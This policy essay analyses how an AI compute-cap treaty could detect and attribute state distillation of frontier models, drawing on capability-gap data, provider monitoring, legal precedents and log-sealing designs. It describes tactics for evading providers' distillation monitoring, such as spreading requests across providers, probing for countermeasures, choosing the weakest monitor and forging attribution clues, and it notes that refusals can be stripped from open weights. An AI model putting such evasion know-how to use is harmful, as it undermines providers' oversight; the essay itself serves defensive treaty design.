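Some collections of outputs are public. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia has published the data it used to refine its latest Nemotron models, which are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Other collections are private, but a government could demand them. CNAS points out that a 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations, which would include the transfer stations that resell Claude and GPT, to cooperate with the security services. It adds that some stations' traffic runs over state-linked telecom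 carriers. Those carriers would normally see only encrypted data, so the stations' own logs would be the better source.

### What a cheating state would lose

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had measured a gap of three months and about 7 points.

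Newer figures cover narrower skills and show longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the delay at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photos of furniture assembly. CAISI's general estimates are also higher than Epoch AI's. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

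The choice of test explains part of the disagreement, as some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 illustrate.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PortBench (translating programs, unpublished test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

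GLM-5.2 kept up on familiar exams but scored only about half as well as GPT-5.5 on an unpublished programming test and on hacking. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often reach open models through third-party hosts, which may serve degraded versions and make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 itself. Closed models also tend to be more robust in everyday use than open models with similar scores, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). A fair estimate of the general gap is therefore four to eight months, though it could be larger for a particular skill.

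A delay measured in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

Under a treaty that capped training compute, the size of the capability gap between open-weight and closed models would matter more than how many months apart they are. Today, a state that can't reach the best closed model can wait a few months for an open-weight model that matches it. A cap would end that progress. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost six times the MIRI draft's ceiling, so nobody could lawfully train another model the same way. The gap would stay at whatever size it was when the treaty took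 effect, so the date would matter. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives an approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025.

An open-weight teacher also offers little to a state whose student is the same open-weight model, because the student would mostly be learning from answers it could already give. The state could still gain something by keeping only the correct answers, or by using another open-weight model that is better at one skill, but it would give up most of what a stronger teacher could add. If distillation from the best closed model could close half of an 8-point gap, a state that used an open-weight teacher instead would forgo about 4 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.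 The assumption that distillation could close half the gap is a guess, since no published experiment has measured this at state scale.

For hacking, the loss may be smaller than the scores suggest, because closed models refuse more often. Z.AI stopped using Fable for its hacking exercises after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also remove its refusals.

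### The least protected provider

A state doesn't need open-weight models if it can find a closed provider that monitors badly. OpenAI argues that collectors will move to whichever provider is least protected, so one company can't solve the problem by improving its own defences.

Suppose three providers sell equally good teacher models and would detect a state's distillation campaign with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%. The average is 53%, but a state that knows these figures will choose the provider with the 10% rate. In practice the teachers differ in quality, but not by much. These are some of the leading models on Epoch AI's list in May 2026.

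| Company | Country | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.AI | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

Switching from the best American model to the weakest of these four would have lost about 4 points, and switching to the best Chinese model about 8. The margins of error are wide enough that neighbouring models could swap places. Later models have narrowed the gap between the countries by some measures. SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 158. K3 also tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of text answers on the comparison site Arena, according to Axios' *China's open-weight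 Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that K3 performed significantly below the newest cyber-capable models.

Collectors' behaviour only partly supports OpenAI's argument. The three American agencies say that Chinese companies deliberately spread their work over several providers and check answer quality to detect countermeasures, so a company that found weakened answers at one provider could quickly switch to another. But when Anthropic banned thousands of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba returned to Claude through new ones. OpenAI also benefits if its competitors have to match its defences, because customers who dislike strict checks then have fewer alternatives.

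For a treaty, this means that the chance of catching a careful state depends on the provider with the weakest detection among those whose models are good enough. Improving a strong provider's detection rate from 90% to 95% would achieve little while another stayed at 10%. The treaty body would do better to set a minimum standard and send its test campaigns to every provider. The provider with the weakest detection may also be missing from general model rankings. CNAS warns that specialised developers may be targets without adequate defences, and names Chai Discovery, which makes models for drug design. A state seeking one dangerous biological capability might care little about a model's general scores.

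A provider outside the treaty has, for the treaty's purposes, a detection rate of zero.

### Three possible memberships

The number of good teacher models outside the treaty depends on who joins it. In each case below, providers monitor their own customers and report to the treaty body, perhaps through their governments.

| Members | Requests under watch | Who watches | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|---|
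| United States and allies | Those to American and allied models | American and allied providers | Chinese providers, open-weight models, members' own models, old collections |
| United States and China | Those to American and Chinese models | American and Chinese providers | Providers in other countries, open-weight models, members' own models, old collections |
| All states with frontier providers | Those to every frontier company's hosted models | All frontier providers | Open-weight models, members' own models, old collections |

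If only the United States and its allies joined the treaty, their providers could catch an ally that distilled Claude or GPT. They would still detect distillation by Chinese companies, but this would not violate the treaty because China would not have joined it. A cheating ally's easiest route would be to buy access to a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot sells well below the price of competing American models, according to Axios. Moonshot would have no duty to report the purchase, although the Chinese government might want to reveal that an American ally was cheating.

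This route could also pass on abilities from American models. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, while Moonshot denies that it created K3 by distillation. If the agencies are right, an ally that used K3 as its teacher would gain some of Fable's abilities without sending Anthropic any requests. CNAS describes the same process within China, where developers can freely distil from a Chinese model that has already learned from an American one.

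A treaty between the United States and China would cover all seven companies in the table of scores. The two countries would formally monitor each other equally, but American providers would be able to see far more distillation than Chinese providers. The best American models are closed, so a Chinese collector has to send requests to someone who runs them. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so an American laboratory could download them, as CAISI did, and Chinese providers would have nothing to report. Alibaba is a partial exception because it sells some of its Qwen models only through an API.

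Countries outside this treaty could also supply teacher models without developing their own. A hosting company in a third country could download K3 and sell access to it, and the treaty's identity checks would not apply to its customers. American cloud companies already host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to CNAS.

A minimum standard could cover every provider of closed frontier models only if every state with such a provider joined. A cheating state could then no longer buy a closed frontier model's answers from a provider with no duty to report. The standard would not affect the use of open-weight models on private machines. Members could agree not to publish the parameters of new models above a certain ability, but they could not recall copies already downloaded. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, calls the risk of misuse from releasing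 dangerous models with open weights "persistent and irreversible".

Even a limit on new releases would be hard to agree on. Lambert warns that Western academics and smaller companies depend on Chinese open-weight models, and that building replacements would take more than six months. LawAI reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy chief, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly excludes open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

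### States that host the teacher

None of the three memberships would reveal distillation inside the company that owns the teacher. Its engineers can run the model on the company's own computers without an account, a payment or an outside request, as they do when they make cheaper versions for customers. They can also use the teacher's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see.

The extra computing would be hard to notice, even for an inspector who measured the activity of every chip in the data centre. If a provider answers 60 million requests a day with 1,000 tokens each, it produces 60 billion tokens a day. Producing another 6.4 billion in-house over 90 days would add about 71 million a day, an increase of 0.12%.

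A host government could also get better access than any customer. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. It did this to measure risk, but a host government, unlike a foreign ministry buying through resellers, could ask for the same access to collect training data.

Distillation between companies in the same country is slightly easier to see. Elon Musk has admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, and in that case OpenAI at least received the requests. But the American government's 2024 proposal for identity checks covered only foreign customers. A treaty that copied that proposal would not require OpenAI to check the identity of an American company that was collecting outputs for the American government.

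The host state gains less from distilling its own company's model than an outsider would, because the model is already in its territory. It gets a cheaper copy, or a head start on a stronger model that it has promised not to build. For other states, distillation is a way to catch up. Query monitoring would therefore restrict states that are behind more than those that are ahead, and it would help the United States keep its lead over China. Chinese negotiators would surely raise this. States with no frontier provider would be even worse off, since every closed frontier model would belong to a foreign company. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides states that had nuclear weapons when it was written from everyone else.

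One remedy would be to make developers log the outputs they generate for their own training and let inspectors check a sample. Companies would resist because the logs would reveal how they build their models, and the developer would still decide what went into them. Aguirre's proposal to add the teacher's computing to the student's total would also cover in-house distillation, if inspectors could find out it had happened. Under the MIRI draft, they probably wouldn't find out. Scher and colleagues would have the treaty body test the abilities of models from mid-sized training runs, partly to track progress that happens despite the bans. Those tests would begin at 10^22 FLOP, about four times what the 70-billion-parameter student in the first section needed.

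## What would count as proof in a treaty dispute

A government accused of breaking a treaty by distillation would probably deny it, and somebody would have to decide whether a provider's evidence was good enough. No court or treaty body has decided such a case. The closest precedents are disputes over sea mines, genocide, chemical weapons and a bombed reactor, and the bodies that judged them required different degrees of certainty.

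### What courts and inspectors have asked for

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died by Britain's count. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Its best witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen crews load mines onto two Yugoslav ships that sailed a few days before the explosions. The court found in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) that this did not prove those ships had laid the mines off Albania. It gave little weight to what the officer had heard from others, and it did not accept Yugoslavia's alliance with Albania as proof of collusion.

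Britain won on a smaller claim, that Albania must have known about the minefield. The judges reasoned that because a state controls its own territory, a foreign victim often can't obtain direct proof and may rely more freely on indirect evidence. But the inferences from that evidence must leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Albania later protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines.

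The Court held that control of territory did not prove Albania's knowledge or shift the burden of proof to it. But the Court also said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and that claiming ignorance is not a sufficient answer.

The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for graver charges. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide, calls for "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide took place and that the state was responsible for it. For the lesser charge of failing to prevent genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". Secretly building a forbidden AI model is far less grave than genocide but still serious, so a court would probably apply something like the Corfu test.

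A court might never hear the case, because the International Court of Justice can judge only states that consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent. The treaty body's own investigators would more likely decide whether a violation occurred, and investigators usually require less proof than a court.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needs "reasonable grounds" to name the perpetrators of an attack, a standard it describes as usual for fact-finding bodies (OPCW, 2023). On that basis it blamed Syria's air force for a 2018 chlorine attack on the town of Douma. Its team tested rival explanations during a two-year investigation. They examined 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and simulations (Al-Monitor, 2023). Syria doesn't recognise the team's authority (The Journal, 2023).

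A government acting alone can require even less proof. American officials can put a company on the Entity List if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it acts against American security interests. According to Just Security, the providers' disclosures of February 2026 meet that test. But the test applies to a company, and no foreign government has agreed to be bound by the result.

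### Fifteen years to confirm a reactor

The IAEA's case against Syria is the closest parallel, because Syria had destroyed much of the evidence. Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria in September 2007, and within seven weeks Syria had cleared and levelled the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles. Syria said that the particles came from the Israeli missiles and that the building was a military one with no nuclear purpose. It then refused to provide documents or allow further visits.

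The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how the agency reached a conclusion about a bombed site in Syria. Inspectors compared images supplied by member states with a radar image that the agency had obtained itself. They also checked Syria's claim that the site's pumps supplied a civilian water plant, and found that no pipe connected the two until Syria added one after the bombing.

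The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In a footnote it explained that absolute proof of compliance or cheating is impossible, so it must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It made no finding on three other suspected sites because it knew too little about them.

The finding had little effect. The IAEA's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council (Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*). Russia and China voted against, and either could veto action by the Council. The United States had urged the agency's head to demand a "special inspection", but he did not, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary from June 2011.

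Inspectors could confirm this only after Syria's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let them in. They found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Zappei, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, 2026). The board closed the case without a dissenting vote in September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past*, 2026). North Korea's suspected help was still an open question, and the agency's head said nobody had asked him to pursue it (Zappei and Colborne, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

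The 2011 inference was sound, which is encouraging because a treaty on distillation would also have to rely on inference. But a distilled model would leave much less evidence than a reactor, since a ministry could delete the model's parameters in minutes and there would be no fuel rods to dig up later.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

*Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, sets out whose acts count as a state's. What a ministry or an army does always counts. So does the conduct of a company that the law has given governmental powers, and conduct that a government later adopts as its own. For other private conduct, the test is whether the company acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". State ownership alone isn't enough.

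Judges have read "control" strictly. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. When Nicaragua sued, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the contras' abuses were not American acts, because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court applied the same test to each operation separately. Serbia had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and given their army considerable support, but Bosnia could not show that Serbia had ordered or controlled the massacre at Srebrenica. A group can also count as part of the state if it depends on the state completely and is merely its instrument, but the Bosnian Serb army did not meet that test either.

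| Who collects the outputs | Would the collection count as the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A ministry, through its own accounts | Yes |
| A company that a ministry ordered to distil a particular model | Yes, if the accuser can prove the order |
| A state-owned company building its own product | Not because of ownership alone |
| A private company, with officials merely aware | No |
| A company that later gives its data to a ministry | Probably not, but the ministry's own training would |

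General closeness between a company and its government would prove little. Just Security mentions dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, but those purchases don't show that the army told DeepSeek to collect Claude's answers. Even if the American agencies proved their claim of "likely" government awareness, they would still need to show that the government directed the collection.

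### A duty to stop one's own companies

A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring each state to prevent distillation campaigns by anyone on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires members to prohibit their citizens and companies from doing what it prohibits governments from doing.

In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice cleared Serbia of committing genocide and of complicity in it, but found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent it. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state and could hardly have been unaware of the danger, yet it did nothing. Bosnia had to prove only that Serbia had means of trying to stop the killing and plainly didn't use them, not that they would certainly have worked.

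Under such a duty, an accuser would have to prove that a campaign took place, that the government knew or had good reason to know, and that it did too little. Government awareness is therefore central, though it is almost irrelevant to whether a company's conduct counts as the state's. The accuser can easily prove this second point once it has sent the government a dated notice with the company's name, the campaign's dates and the teacher model.

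The accuser would still have to prove the distillation campaign itself, by analogy with the duty to prevent genocide, which a state breaches only if genocide actually happens. A treaty could therefore add a separate duty to investigate. A state that received a credible notice would have to preserve the suspected company's servers, question its staff and reply within, say, 30 days. If it ignored the notice, it would be in breach whether or not the campaign was real. A government could still run a sham investigation, but it would have to put a false account in writing, which inspectors could later check.

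The duty to investigate would also apply to the accusing countries. The United States would have to investigate xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs if the treaty covered distillation between companies in the same country.

Remedies are another weak point. Bosnia received no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because the Court couldn't establish that Serbian action would have averted it. The Court instead formally declared that Serbia had broken its obligation. A treaty that relied on a duty to prevent would need to set its own consequences, such as suspending access to members' models.

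### How far each kind of evidence could go

The table gives a rough judgement of what a provider's evidence could establish, assuming that the records are genuine.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, timing and repeated prompts | Reasonable grounds that someone collected outputs in bulk | The customer's identity and purpose |
| Shared cards and infrastructure | Near certainty that one operator ran the accounts | The operator may be only a reseller |
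| Metadata matched to named staff | Reasonable grounds that a company's employees took part | Whether the company told them to |
| Training code in the requests | Purpose, beyond reasonable doubt in a clear case | Who ordered the work |
| A watermark in the student | Beyond reasonable doubt that it trained on the teacher's text, in a strong result | Who collected the text, and how |

In the Corfu case, the judges gave special weight to separate facts that fitted together and led to a single conclusion. A provider could build such a case against a company if staff metadata linked a group of accounts to the company, some of those accounts had asked the teacher to debug the company's training code, and the company's published model showed a stronger watermark from the answers sent to those accounts than from answers sent to other customers. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but it would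 be hard to find one that explained all three. This evidence would probably satisfy the Corfu test for whether the company had distilled the teacher.

None of it bears much on whether a government was behind the company. In the earlier example, a provider had only a 2.9% chance of having found a state programme, mostly because governments directed just one in 20 of the efforts to train a rival model. If better evidence made the provider 99% sure of both the bulk collection and its purpose, the chance would be

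0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 4.9%,

which is far below reasonable grounds. Only evidence about the government itself could change the one-in-20 figure, such as a contract, a budget line, a defector's testimony or the student model running on a ministry's computers.

The argument that Albania must have known would be hard to make about distillation. The Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a look-out post on a moonless night, and people at the post saw and heard it. A Chinese telecom carrier that passes on a laboratory's requests sees encrypted traffic to a foreign server, which looks much like any other company's. A test of what officials could have noticed would probably favour the Chinese government, unless somebody had already told it about the distillation.

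Hearsay would also be a problem. Anthropic says other companies corroborated some of its February attributions, but a tribunal that followed the Corfu judges would want to see those companies' own records, because Anthropic's description of them would be second-hand.

### How accusations over cyberattacks have fared

For more than a decade, governments have used similar evidence to blame each other for cyberattacks. The International Court of Justice has never ruled on who carried out a cyberattack, so challenges to these accusations have come from the accused governments and independent security researchers.

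In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for breaking into Sony Pictures' computers, citing similarities in the malware and shared network addresses. North Korea denied it and proposed a joint investigation, and several security specialists found the published evidence thin. Weeks later the FBI's director added that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide their connections and had used addresses that only North Koreans used. In 2018, nearly four years after the accusation, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer and published a long affidavit that traced email accounts, devices and shared code. After this much fuller disclosure, few specialists still doubted the accusation, although North Korea said the man didn't exist and no court has tested the evidence at trial.

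Forged clues are the bigger danger. Part of the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea appeared to match the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had faked the match, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Someone could fake a distillation campaign in a similar way. Anthropic linked Moonshot to its campaign partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and an impostor could read the same profiles. Paying to fake 3.4 million exchanges just to embarrass a start-up would make little sense, and the companies' other conduct also makes a fake unlikely here. A state would have a stronger motive if it wanted to wreck a treaty or have a rival sanctioned.

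A group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed in 2015 that governments should substantiate accusations of this kind. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to publish evidence, and governments often hold it back to protect their sources. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not explaining how it had linked the July campaign to Moonshot. A treaty body could not work if accusers withheld their evidence in this way.

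### An accuser with the only copy of the logs

A provider would hold most of the evidence, and it would gain commercially if a treaty body found a rival's home state in breach. That interest needn't disqualify it as a witness. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain was suing for damages, and its own navy had swept the mines and taken two of them to Malta for examination. The International Court of Justice still relied on much of this evidence after its own experts had checked it. Investigators could compare British claims with the damaged ships and a coastline that anyone could visit. A provider's logs would be harder to check because they are files on its own computers, which its staff could edit.

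Providers wouldn't be parties to the treaty, so their governments would have to bring the case for them. When Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the Corfu Channel case, supplied documents in Albania's defence, the International Court of Justice admitted them only with reservations. In the Bosnian genocide case, the judges treated the findings of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as highly persuasive because lawyers had cross-examined the witnesses. They also valued a UN report on Srebrenica for its care, its range of sources and its authors' independence. A provider's blog post has not been tested in this way, so at a minimum, the analysts who made the attribution should have to answer questions from the accused state's experts.

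### Sealing the logs in advance

A provider can make its logs hard to alter undetected without showing them to anyone. Each day its software computes a hash of every exchange, the kind of short code that CNAS wants providers to share. It hashes these codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code remains. The provider sends that code to the treaty body, which records the date. If anyone later changed, added or removed an exchange, recomputing the final code would give a different result.

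To prove that a particular exchange was in the log, the provider reveals it together with one code from each round of pairing. For 60 million exchanges a day, the number of rounds is

log₂(60,000,000) ≈ 25.8, so 26.

The proof takes up 832 bytes, at 32 bytes per code, and exposes no other customer's text. The software should add a random number to each exchange before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a prompt and check the guess against the codes. The provider would have to seal payment records, network addresses and account details in the same way, since the attribution depends on them.

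Sealing proves that a record hasn't changed since a given day, but not that it was true. A provider could invent a campaign in a rival's name and seal the false record, though it would have to do so before any dispute began. Outside records would make this harder, because a real campaign would leave traces with card companies, email services and cloud platforms, and a forger would need all of those traces to match.

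A provider could also leave exchanges out of the log. The treaty body could detect careless omissions by sending requests from its own test accounts and asking for proof that they appear in the log. If the provider had dropped 1% of exchanges at random, 500 checks would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of finding at least one missing. The checks would find nothing if the provider had dropped only the traffic of one favoured customer, such as its own government.

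The method also requires the provider to keep the text, because a hash is useless without the exchange it came from. At 6,000 tokens per exchange and four bytes per token, 60 million exchanges take up about 1.4 terabytes a day, or roughly a petabyte over two years. A large provider could easily afford the storage. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than cost, because customers and regulators would object to keeping two years of everyone's conversations where thieves and police might try to get them. Providers could keep full text only for accounts their monitors had flagged, but then they couldn't go back and examine a campaign they had missed at first.

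### Neutral inspectors

Someone still has to read the sealed logs. The Corfu judges appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. When the officers' first report seemed inconclusive, the Court sent them to inspect the sites, and both sides could comment on the report. A treaty body could similarly keep a list of engineers whom every member has approved before any dispute arises.

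The inspectors could check a random sample of the accounts a provider attributed to one campaign. If the provider named 5,000 accounts and the inspectors found no mistakes in a sample of 300, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% were wrong. They could also rerun the provider's monitor on sealed traffic, repeat a watermark test with a key the provider deposited earlier, and ask banks to confirm payments.

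Most people able to do this work have ties to a large AI company or hope to work for one. The inspectors would also use the provider's computers and rely on its staff to explain the records. And they might be able to inspect only one side. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection in China would need China's consent, so inspectors could check the provider's log thoroughly but have no access to the suspected student model. As the Syrian case showed, an agency can still draw an inference when a state shuts it out. A treaty could go further by stating in advance that a state which refuses access to a named computer loses the benefit of the doubt about what was there.

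### Confidential review

A provider can't safely publish its full evidence, but it could show everything to a small panel. The accused state could choose experts to examine the evidence in a closed room, without taking copies and under penalties for disclosure. The panel would then publish its conclusion, the standard of proof it applied and a summary of its reasons.

International judges have usually avoided punishing states for withholding evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. In the Bosnian case, Serbia withheld the full text of some documents, and the Court declined to order their release because Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. A treaty panel should be stricter with the accuser, because the accuser chose to bring the case. If a provider won't show the panel how it linked an account to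 a laboratory, the panel should leave that link out of its findings.

Experts who have seen the provider's methods can't forget them, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the accused state would probably send people who could use the knowledge. The state could instead choose experts from the neutral list, which would protect the methods better but give the state less reason to trust the result.

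No arrangement would force a state to accept a finding. Syria turned down the IAEA's repeated offers to protect its military secrets during an investigation, and it rejected the chemical weapons team's authority. Confidential review would be most useful for persuading the other members, who have to decide how to respond. Unlike Syria's allies in 2011, they may have no strong view.
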